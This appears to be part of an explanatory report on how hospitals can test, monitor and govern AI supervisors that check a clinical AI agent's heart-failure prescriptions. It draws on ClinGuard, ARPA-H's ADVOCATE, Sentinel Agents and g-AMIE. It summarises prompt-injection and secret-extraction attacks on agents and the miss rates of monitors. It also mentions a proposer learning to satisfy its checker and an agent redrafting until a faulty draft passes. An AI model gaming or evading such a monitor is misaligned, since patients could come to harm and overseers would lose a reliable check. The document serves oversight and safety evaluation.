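All three methods need more cases than people tend to expect. A supervisor that catches all 20 of 20 planted faults could still have a miss rate of 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the hospital would need to see it catch 59 faults in a row. If the supervisor missed 15 of 300, the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%. For Anthropic's 52 real cases, the range is about 9% to 30%. Any target for a miss rate, including those in ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme, should therefore come with a minimum number of test cases.

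### ClinGuard's bench test

To test ClinGuard, Wu and colleagues took 200 proposals for artificial patients and 100 based on old hospital records, and made five faulty copies of each. They counted a fault as intercepted only if the relevant check fired on the faulty copy and not on the original.

| Planted fault | Artificial patients (200 of each) | Hospital records (100 of each) |
|---|---|---|
| A required document removed | 56.5% | 37.0% |
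| A policy that doesn't exist cited | 99.0% | 100% |
| A step taken before its checkpoint | 100% | 100% |
| An out-of-date snapshot of the patient's data | 100% | 100% |
| Partly finished work reported as complete | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% | 87.4% |

The low scores for missing documents are due more to the records than to ClinGuard. None of the original proposals had the required screening form, so the check already flagged every control. Removing a document still made the verdict stricter, from a return to a block, in 95% of the artificial cases and 91% of the hospital ones.

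The check for invented policies unexpectedly fired on 2 of the 200 unaltered control proposals. Both contained malformed identifiers that the proposer had produced by itself. The checks for skipped checkpoints, old snapshots and unfinished work never fired on a control.

These results are good, but the test was narrow. Wu and colleagues derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so the test shows that the checks work as designed but not how many errors fall outside those rules, such as a wrong judgement that a breathless patient needs a higher dose. The team plans to build a separate set of faults from incident reports and from errors that clinicians label during shadow mode.

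The test also doesn't measure whether ClinGuard can let good work through. In the separate timing tests, it approved none of 674 proposals and sent 656 back for revision, for an average of 2.5 rounds. Nearly all of the revised proposals improved, but all 674 still ended up with staff. Only 20.5% of the 674 contained a fault serious enough for a block, and only 5% had one that warranted a block for a safety or financial reason, so staff would have had to read about 20 cases to find one of those. A hospital would need to fix its records before it could measure a useful false alarm rate.

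### Sentinel Agents and the perfect score

ClinGuard's paper compares it with an earlier system whose result looks better, described in Gosmar and Dahl's *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). In that system, supervisors watch the messages AI agents send one another. In the demonstration, three agents planned a trip while the researchers injected 162 attacks: 110 attempts to override the agents' instructions, 49 attempts to extract secrets and 3 prompts designed to produce false claims. The supervisor detected all 162.

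In Gosmar and Dahl's test, the supervisor flagged all 162 harmful messages but didn't stop any of them, because the researchers had switched off the function that isolates a misbehaving agent. More importantly, the test contained no harmless messages, so a program that flagged everything would have got the same score. Gosmar and Dahl acknowledge this and call the results preliminary.

They later ran a much better test, with 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. Many of the harmless ones were deliberately tricky, such as messages that quoted an attack to discuss it.

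| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four text patterns | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, a small language model | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B, a somewhat larger one | 83.8% | 11.4% |
| Text patterns, a behaviour check and Gemma together | 83.8% | 16.8% |

The combined system caught every easy attack but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. Adding the text patterns to Gemma caught no further attacks and raised 27 more false alarms.

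In this test, 83% of the messages flagged by the combined system were real attacks, but half of all the messages were attacks, far more than in normal use. With the same error rates, the heart failure supervisor would miss 49 serious errors and flag 1,630 sound proposals, and only 13% of its flags would be correct. A vendor's figure for the share of correct flags is therefore useless to a hospital unless the proportion of faulty cases in the test was similar to the hospital's own.

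### Choosing and changing a cutoff

Gosmar and Dahl's data also show how much a cutoff can matter. Both models gave each message risk scores, and the researchers first used the same cutoffs for both. Qwen3 looked far worse, but much of the difference arose because it tended to give lower scores. The researchers then chose a new cutoff using half of the messages and tested it on the other half. Qwen3's catch rate rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. A hospital that compares several models should choose a cutoff for each on one set of cases and compare them on another.

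A fixed rule has no score to adjust, but it still needs testing. Wu and colleagues require three kinds of test case before a rule may block anything. For the rule against increases when potassium is above 5.0, they could be:

- a case where the rule must fire, because the newest potassium is 5.8
- a case where it must not fire, because the newest potassium is 4.4
- a case where it must abstain, because the record has no result from the last 14 days

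After any change to a rule, the hospital reruns these cases and a stored set of past proposals. Someone reviews every proposal that the new version blocks and the old one allowed. When the new version allows something the old one blocked, a named person has to approve it. This second check is stricter because staff will soon report a new false alarm, while a new miss could go unnoticed for months.

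The people who tune the supervisor shouldn't see all the faults used to test it. Apollo Research withheld some of the attacks it had designed for Anthropic's checker, then used them to test the checker after Anthropic had strengthened it. The new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An overall score would not have shown these new failures.

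### Signs that a supervisor is failing

A supervisor that passed its tests can get worse later. The hospital usually can't see the misses, so it has to watch for indirect signs. The alarm levels below assume the 5% error rates and 40 proposals a day, which give about three flags on an average day.

| Sign | Possible causes | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals close to 100% | The check isn't running, or the proposer has learned to satisfy it | 100 approvals in a row |
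| Many stops close together | A broken laboratory connection, a faulty new rule or a bad batch of drafts | 10 flags in one day |
| Gradual change after a model update | The new version is more lenient or stricter | A cumulative-sum alarm on weekly flags |
| Missed planted faults | The supervisor has lost an ability it had | Any miss of a fault it used to catch |
| More overrides by the pharmacist | Alert fatigue, or more false alarms | An override rate well above 63% |

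Chance alone would produce 100 approvals in a row about once every four years, and 10 flags in a day on fewer than 1 day in 1,000. Wu and colleagues have ClinGuard raise an alarm if the approval rate reaches 100% when nobody has recently changed a policy. When stops cluster, they want the system to reduce the proposer's autonomy within seconds, so that staff must approve each action until someone finds the cause.

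Gradual changes are harder to detect, because no single day or week looks unusual. The cumulative-sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small departures from normal until the total is too large to be chance. To detect a fall in the number of flags, the hospital calculates each week

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + normal flags − slack − this week's flags)

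The slack absorbs ordinary variation, and the total can't go below zero, so a good month can't offset a bad one that follows. In this invented example, the normal number is 15 flags a week, the slack is 2, and the alarm goes off when the total passes 15. The vendor updates the supervisor's model after week 1.

| Week | Flags | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 |
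| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 11 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 8 | 9 | 17 (alarm) |

None of these weeks is remarkable by itself, but seven low weeks in a row are. A smaller slack or a lower alarm level would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The hospital should run a second total to detect increases.

The alarm doesn't show why the number of flags has fallen. The supervisor may have become lenient, or the proposer may have improved. The hospital can use planted faults to distinguish between the two. If the supervisor still catches them as often as before, the proposer has probably improved.

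Wu and colleagues recalculate the normal level whenever the rules, the type of task or the proposer's model changes. This is necessary because the old level no longer applies. But if an update makes the supervisor lenient and the hospital then measures a new normal level, that leniency becomes the standard and the alarm never goes off. The hospital should first run the updated system on its stored faults and in shadow mode, and set the new level only if the system passes. It also needs a contract that bars the vendor from changing the model without notice.

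### Who checks the checker?

If the proposer needs a supervisor because it makes mistakes, the supervisor seems to need one too, and so on without end. Adding a second supervisor to judge every verdict would be a poor solution because it would nearly double the work of checking, add more false alarms, and leave any blind spot it shared with the others.

The chain can end because testing a supervisor doesn't require better judgement than the supervisor has. Someone who plants a potassium result of 5.8 already knows the correct verdict, so she can tell whether the supervisor failed. She also doesn't have to look at all 10,000 proposals, since a few hundred planted faults a year are enough to estimate the miss rate for the kinds of error they cover.

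Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into layers in a way that fits this answer. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at results across many cases and leads to changes in the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. For the heart failure system, the work could look like this:

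| Who | What they check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Each proposal | 40 times a day |
| Pharmacist | Flagged proposals | About 3 times a day |
| Clinical safety lead | Planted faults, alarms, overrides and patients' later potassium results | Weekly |
| Outside auditor | Whether the tests took place and the hospital acted on them | Yearly |

Each person in the table has a narrower question than the one before, and less material to read. The later potassium results are particularly useful because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. If patients whose increases the supervisor approved start to come back with readings above 5.5, something may be wrong even if every test looks good. Some patients will have high readings after a reasonable increase, so the safety lead should compare the rate of high readings with the rate before the system went live.

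The safety lead needs the power to switch the supervisor to shadow mode, or to take prescribing away from the proposer, without asking the vendor or waiting for a committee. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm but no means of doing so. A safety lead who could only write reports would be in that position, unable to stop a dose.

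## Putting a supervisor into clinical care

The US government is paying for a system much like the one in the heart failure example. In January 2026, ARPA-H invited proposals for a programme called ADVOCATE, in which one AI manages patients' heart disease between clinic visits and a second AI supervises it. The programme's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, expects the supervisor to be harder to build, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

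### What ADVOCATE asks for

Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and heart failure drugs need repeated adjustment over months. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in major patient registries were on target doses of at least three of the four main drug classes.

Under ADVOCATE, a clinician will prescribe the heart-care agent to a patient, who can talk to it at any hour. The agent will read the patient's medical record and data from wearable devices, answer questions, move appointments and change prescriptions. According to Apadula, in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*, ARPA-H originally wanted the agent to treat people recovering from heart attacks too, but an amendment narrowed its scope to heart failure.

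The supervisory agent will read what the patient tells the heart-care agent and what that agent does in response. It must assess the risk of acting or not acting, the urgency of the patient's condition, the accuracy of the output and the uncertainty in the agent's reasoning. It then lets the output proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the heart-care agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor triggers a hard stop and puts the agent into a safe mode.

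This gives the supervisor two verdicts on each output rather than four. Because it can't send a draft back, the heart-care agent can't keep redrafting until a bad version gets through, but a clinician has to deal with every fault, including a missing date. The supervisor must also consider inaction, so it could raise the alarm about a potassium of 5.8 even if the heart-care agent had proposed nothing.

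Safe mode needs a careful definition, because an agent that went silent could leave a patient with worsening symptoms and nobody to tell. For the spironolactone patient, a sensible safe mode would block prescription changes but still pass her messages to a nurse.

ARPA-H says it wants to move past the present arrangement, in which clinicians review and approve a model's outputs before anyone acts on them. In its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it tells applicants that "more automation is preferred" for both agents. Even so, the health systems that test the agents must require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations, and they will have to decide whether raising a patient's spironolactone dose is one.

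### How independent the two agents will be

ARPA-H requires the supervisor to be developed and trained separately, to prevent overfitting and what it calls "AI sycophancy", in which one AI agrees too readily with another. A company could apply to build both agents, but only through separate, technically independent proposals. The health systems that run the trials could not apply to build either agent.

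These rules still allow the two agents to share a lot. ARPA-H doesn't want anyone to train a foundation model, the large general-purpose model an agent is built on, from scratch, and it doesn't require the two teams to start from different ones. Both agents will train on records from the same health systems and learn from the feedback of the same clinical teams. If those records omit results from urgent care clinics, neither agent will have the 5.8.

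The teams will also have to work closely together, since ARPA-H wants to combine the agents into a single product. Some cooperation is unavoidable, because the supervisor needs a reliable connection to the agent it controls. But if its developers tune the supervisor against one heart-care agent for two years, it may become good at finding that agent's familiar errors and worse at finding new ones. The outside evaluator could test for this by planting faults that neither team has seen.

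### When the supervisor does more than check

Besides having the supervisor judge the heart-care agent's proposals, ARPA-H wants a common protocol that lets the supervisor take "direct live control" of the agent and change its operating settings for care management.

Some changes to the agent's settings would only restrict it. If the supervisor notices several bad spironolactone drafts, it might require a pharmacist's approval for every further dose increase, which would route a whole class of proposals at once. Other settings could determine treatment, such as how quickly the agent raises doses or the highest potassium level it accepts. If the supervisor raised the potassium limit from 5.0 to 5.5, it would then judge drafts it had helped shape, and it would have the same conflict of interest as a critic that rewrites the answer.

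A hospital could keep most of the benefit by letting the supervisor tighten only a short list of settings. Only a named person could loosen them again, and the log would record each change. Tightening also needs a time limit, because a supervisor that slows every dose increase for months withholds effective treatment even if it never stops a proposal.

### Targets that need a definition

ARPA-H has published targets for the supervisor's first and second years.

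| What the supervisor must do | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the heart-care agent's accuracy | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Recognise high-quality treatment recommendations | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Measure how often the agent invents information | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Judge how uncertain the agent's conclusions are | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Judge urgency and the risk of an intervention | Above 90% | Above 97% |
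| Judge whether the agent gave a task to the right member of staff | Above 90% | Above 97% |
| Respond to a query | Within 3 seconds | Within 1 second |

The heart-care agent has its own limit on serious errors, 5% in the first year and 3% in the second. The 3% limit happens to match the error rate assumed for the 10,000 heart failure proposals. At that rate, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time and would pass if "above 95%" means overall accuracy, so the evaluator should report misses and false alarms separately.

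That evaluator is the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which ARPA-H named when it announced the winning teams in September 2026. The programme's budget is $62.7 million, with up to $33.7 million in the first year. These dates are right only if the programme's 39 months began with the awards.

| Month | What should happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Clinicians and patients try the first prototypes | March 2027 |
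| 9 | Johns Hopkins tests both agents on simulated patients | June 2027 |
| 12 | ARPA-H decides which teams continue | September 2027 |
| 21 | Johns Hopkins tests the agents with human users and compares the heart-care agents with cardiologists | June 2028 |
| 24 | ARPA-H chooses again, and the heart-care teams owe the FDA their applications | September 2028 |
| 24–39 | Health systems compare the heart-care agent with usual care in randomised studies | Until December 2029 |

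The last stage will measure hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and other serious harm. It will compare patients who have the supervised heart-care agent with patients who receive usual care. This can show whether the whole system helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the supervisor. Measuring the supervisor's contribution would require a third group that has the agent with some other safeguard, such as a pharmacist who approves every change.

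### Stanford's three-stage supervisor

Three companies will build competing heart-care agents, but only Stanford University will build a supervisor. This will test whether one supervisor can work with three quite different agents, though it leaves ARPA-H with no alternative if Stanford's supervisor misses its targets.

Stanford plans three stages, each of which uses more computing power than the last:

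1. A filter looks for outliers, meaning outputs or cases unlike those the system normally handles.
2. A set of rules screens the output.
3. An auditing agent researches the case in depth and gives a reason for its judgement of each claim.

The spironolactone draft would probably pass the first stage, since an increase from 25 to 50 mg is ordinary. The rules would catch it if they used the newest potassium result, 5.8. Otherwise the audit would have to find that result. ARPA-H's description leaves open whether an early stage may approve a proposal by itself. If it may, this draft might never reach the audit.

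The one-second target makes the problem worse, because in-depth research into a patient's record is unlikely to finish that quickly. ARPA-H may apply the target only to the quick stages, or the audit may run after the agent has acted. A later audit can still improve the system and sometimes lead to a timely correction, but it can't block the dose beforehand. A patient loses almost nothing if the check on a prescription change takes ten minutes.

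Two of the heart-care agents will contain rule-based safeguards of their own. Updoc's agent will check every proposed action against clinician-approved protocols. Atman Health's agent will use a language model for the conversation and a separate engine, with more than 9,000 written clinical criteria, for the decisions. The third company, Tempus AI, is adding continuous monitoring to its existing patient app.

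These safeguards should let fewer errors reach Stanford's supervisor, but they may also make its second stage less useful. If both sets of rules come from the same guideline, both will miss whatever the guideline omits. The audit will then have to find most of the remaining errors, and the hospital can't estimate its miss rate from how well the rules perform.

### Two systems that researchers have tested

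ADVOCATE has no results yet. Researchers have tested two related medical systems, although neither is strictly check-only.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) imitates the way a difficult case passes from a nurse to a doctor and then to a specialist. One AI chooses the medical roles a case needs, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each agent returns a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. The tier above can accept the case or send it back with feedback. A final agent then reads all the opinions and writes the assessment.

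In tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system chose the action that matched a stated ethical priority in 62.0% of medical triage cases, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. It also gave appropriate answers to 64.6% of prompts that doctors and others had designed to provoke unsafe replies, compared with 60.6% for a debate between models. On multiple-choice questions about health and safety, it led by only 0.7 points, less than the variation in the scores. In another triage study, feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy from 40% to 60%.

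The agents in this system check one another's reasoning, but together they also produce the answer. A higher tier can refuse an escalation, so one well-founded objection may not be enough to stop a mistake. The benchmarks used written questions and images, and nothing in them resembled an order to change a real prescription. The results support several layers of review more strongly than they support a separate supervisor that only checks proposals.

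They do contain one lesson for Stanford. Removing the first-tier agents hurt performance the most. Putting the strongest model in the first tier worked about as well as using it in every tier, while putting weak models there worked less well. The first tier could settle a case on its own, so later tiers might never check its mistakes.

Google's g-AMIE comes closer to clinical practice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is designed to interview patients by text without giving them a diagnosis or personal treatment advice. One agent conducts the interview, and a guardrail agent screens each message before the patient sees it. A third agent then writes a medical note, a proposed plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician can edit all of these and decides whether to send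 the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

The guardrail agent screens messages and revises any that contain advice, with up to three attempts. That makes it a rewriting critic, though a fairly safe one, since its job is to remove advice rather than choose a treatment. Reviewers found that the system had still given individual medical advice in 6 of the 60 test scenarios.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients. Two groups of clinicians interviewed the same "patients" under the same restriction on advice.

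| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first, after physician review | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

An AI produced the scores in the middle row, but independent physicians also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no practice in this unusual way of working. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text took in an earlier study.

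The physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Their edits to the two groups of clinicians' diagnoses tended to help. When a proposer is good, a reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more chances to make the draft worse, which is an argument for letting reviewers object to a draft without rewriting it. However, the independent reviewers judged that most of g-AMIE's edited notes still needed changes that the physicians hadn't made.

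### AI that checks clinicians

In the reverse arrangement, a clinician makes the decision and an AI checks it. Korom and colleagues studied this at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must look at a red warning but can reject it.

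The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who weren't involved in the care reviewed a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups did not report significantly different outcomes. OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, carried out the study with Penda, so both had an interest in a good result.

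AI Consult is closer to a colleague's warning than to a supervisor, because it explains what the clinician should reconsider but can't block anything. However, the clinician forms a view before she sees the AI's, so she is less likely to anchor on a plausible draft. A heart failure service that isn't confident enough to let an AI propose doses could start by having the supervisor check doses its own staff prescribe. This would also show how often the supervisor flags ordinary, acceptable care.

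### Introducing the system in stages

Wu and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy for ClinGuard, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system may do | Example in the heart failure service |
|---|---|---|
| 0: shadow mode | Draft actions without carrying them out | It drafts 50 mg and records the supervisor's objection while the pharmacist treats the patient as usual |
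| 1: copilot | Act after a person approves | The pharmacist signs each dose change |
| 2: bounded autonomy | Carry out defined, low-risk administrative tasks | It books a blood test that a clinician has already ordered |

The hospital grants a level for one type of task, in one unit and for one version of the procedure. A system that handles appointments well therefore gains no freedom to prescribe, and it must earn its level again after a major update.

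None of these levels allows the system to change a drug dose without a signature, so ADVOCATE aims to go further than ClinGuard. A hospital following ADVOCATE would need another level that allows a few clinical actions without one. It could begin with actions that would do little harm if wrong, such as a short pause in spironolactone when potassium is above 5.5, with a pharmacist's review the same day. It should add dose increases much later, if at all.

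Moving up a level should depend on evidence rather than a date. Suppose the hospital will accept serious errors in at most 0.5% of the proposals that the supervisor approves. It could require 600 approved proposals in a row without a serious error, which would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%. But if the true rate were 0.16%, as in the earlier example with error rates of 5%, the system would fail this test about 62% of the time. A better test, with the same confidence, would allow up to 5 serious errors in 2,100 approved proposals. The same system would pass this test about 87% of the time. At 40 proposals a day, it would take about 57 working days.

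Clinicians would have to examine all 2,100 proposals closely, because a quick signature at Level 1 doesn't prove that a dose was right. Even so, the test would cover only the conditions of those 57 days, which might not include a laboratory outage or a patient who takes a rare combination of drugs.

Reductions in autonomy should be automatic. ClinGuard lowers the system's autonomy after near-misses, long delays, unequal performance between groups of patients or unusual agreement between proposer and supervisor. A warning about a single case can stop an action in progress, while a trend across many cases can only reduce what the system may do next. In bench tests, the software reacted to triggers in under half a millisecond, though detecting a problem will take far longer. Wu and colleagues haven't tried these triggers in live care.

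After a downgrade, the work returns to people. The heart failure pharmacist would have to approve 40 proposals a day, which takes about two hours, so the hospital needs to keep that time available. If it has given those hours to another service, managers will be under pressure to restore the system's autonomy before anyone knows what went wrong.

### Duke's trial plan

Wu and colleagues propose to test ClinGuard at Duke Health in a stepped-wedge trial. All participating hospital units start with usual care and switch to the new system at different times, in random order. Researchers can then compare units that have switched with those that haven't, and each unit before and after its switch. The design suits a hospital that wants every unit to have the system eventually. Its weakness is that care may change during the trial for other reasons, which the analysis must account for.

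Each unit will begin in shadow mode and then move to Level 1, where staff approve every action that affects anyone outside the system. The main outcomes are how long it takes to place a patient in a nursing facility and how much work staff have to redo. The researchers will also record near-misses, problems that ClinGuard intercepts, and any differences by language, insurance or site. A safety board will oversee preset rules for reducing the system's autonomy or switching it off.

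The trial won't include Level 2 or any heart failure drugs, so it can't show whether a supervisor could replace a clinician's approval. It could show whether a supervisor saves time while clinicians still give approval. Wu and two colleagues have applied for a patent on the methods, which gives them a stake in the outcome and makes the independent safety board more important.

Restrictions in electronic medical record systems may slow down any such trial. The companies that sell these systems generally let outside software read data, but they tightly restrict its ability to place orders or send referrals. ClinGuard doesn't yet have a connection for sending actions to a commercial record system, and without one a supervisor can only give warnings.

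In a separate role in ADVOCATE, Duke leads a consortium that will test the heart-care and supervisory agents across five health systems with large rural populations, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*. Its technical lead, the cardiologist Manesh Patel, says AI in medicine has "great promise but little proof". Kaiser Permanente will run the other large test, with shadow-mode trials followed by randomised ones across 21 medical centres.

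### Can a supervisor replace a clinician's approval?

Doctors' organisations have reacted warily to ADVOCATE. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), said that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety." In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for AI agents in clinical work, with four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in what situations, and who answers for its actions (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). Its underlying principle is that an agent needs supporting evidence before it takes on a clinical function and must keep performing well afterwards. This allows for autonomy in principle, but no heart failure agent yet has such evidence.

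Other doctors doubt that a clinician's approval offers much protection. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who can't be relied on as a failsafe. They describe a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's view, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, but if she rejects it, she has to justify her decision in writing and may be liable if the AI is right. Clinicians have to make these judgements about systems they can't inspect, in the little time they have while caring for patients.

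An essay in *JAMA* in August 2026 also favoured autonomous AI, although one of its authors is an investor. ARPA-H argues that there aren't enough clinicians to adjust every patient's drugs, and that an agent that needs a signature for each step can't help them treat many more patients.

The heart failure example shows what the disagreement depends on. In this table, the supervisor has the 5% error rates assumed earlier, and the pharmacist catches 80% of the errors the supervisor flags. She may catch fewer in unmarked drafts, perhaps only a third, as doctors did when they checked AI-drafted replies to patients.

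| Who approves the 10,000 proposals | Serious errors that reach patients | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone, catching a third of errors | 200 | 500 hours |
| Pharmacist alone, catching 80% | 60 | 500 hours |
| Supervisor, with the pharmacist deciding flagged cases | 72 | 38.5 hours |
| Supervisor, with the pharmacist deciding flagged cases and reading all the others, where she catches a third of errors | 67 | 500 hours |

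The pharmacist alone would do better than the supervised system only if she caught more than 76% of errors in unmarked drafts. If she caught a third of them, requiring her approval as well as the supervisor's would prevent 5 more errors and take about 92 hours for each one prevented. A hospital can measure her catch rate by planting errors in drafts before it decides, and that rate matters more to the decision than any general view about human oversight.

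The calculation favours the supervisor partly because it uses a miss rate that nobody has demonstrated for prescribing. It also treats all errors alike. One faulty rule in a supervisor can let the same error through for every patient until somebody notices, whereas a tired pharmacist's mistakes are scattered. A pharmacist who speaks to patients may also learn something that isn't in any record, such as the salt substitute.

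Toro-Tobon and colleagues' criticism doesn't establish that an AI should take over the approval, because clinicians may be a poor final check but a second AI may be too. For now, the better-supported choice is to keep requiring a person's approval for dose increases while the hospital measures how well each performs this check, and to drop the requirement first for actions that are easy to reverse.

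### Who is liable for a harmful approval

Suppose the supervisor never receives the urgent care result, approves the 50 mg, and the patient has a cardiac arrest. She or her family can't sue an AI, so they have to sue a person or an organisation, and the law isn't yet clear about which.

In the United States, a claim against a clinician usually depends on whether she took reasonable care. If she signed the prescription, she is the obvious person to sue. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE on that basis, with the reviewing physician accountable for the decision. If no clinician saw the dose, the patient would have to find fault with an earlier choice, such as prescribing the agent to someone with unstable kidney function.

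The hospital is more exposed to liability when it removes that signature. It chose the system, connected the laboratories, set the thresholds and decided which actions needed no approval. A court could find it negligent for leaving out the urgent care clinics or ignoring a run of missed test faults. Wu and colleagues likewise say that ClinGuard doesn't replace the organisation's responsibility.

The patient might also claim that one of the AI systems was a defective product. The two developers would then have strong reason to blame each other. The heart-care company could point out that the supervisor approved the dose, and the supervisor's developer could reply that it never received the result. The records described earlier would show who was right about the facts, but a court would still have to decide how to divide the blame.

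In the US, manufacturers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, but that defence is harder to apply when no doctor reviews the individual dose. Federal approval can also block claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most such claims against devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims against a device that the FDA cleared because it was similar to an older one. Neither case dealt with De Novo, the route Atman plans to use, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

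The supervisor's legal status is unclear as well. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify it as a medical device development tool, a category for methods of measuring how well devices perform. Qualification means the FDA accepts a tool's measurements for a stated purpose, but it doesn't permit a company to market a product for treating patients. A supervisor that controls whether a dose goes ahead does more than measure, so the FDA may have to regulate it as a medical device too. That would affect the evidence required for the supervisor and the legal claims patients can bring.

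In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A patient has to prove only that a defect caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules should make claims against AI developers easier, but they don't specify how a proposer's developer and a supervisor's developer should share the cost.

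Routing a case also moves some of the legal risk to whoever receives it. If the supervisor reports a potassium of 5.8 and the pharmacist approves 50 mg anyway, the log will show she was warned. This gives her a reason to accept every objection, including the false ones, and patients would lose some of the treatment they need. A hospital can reduce that pressure by agreeing to cover staff who override a flag for a documented clinical reason. It should also settle in its contracts which company pays when the supervisor approves a harmful dose, and confirm that its insurance covers treatment that no clinician reviewed.
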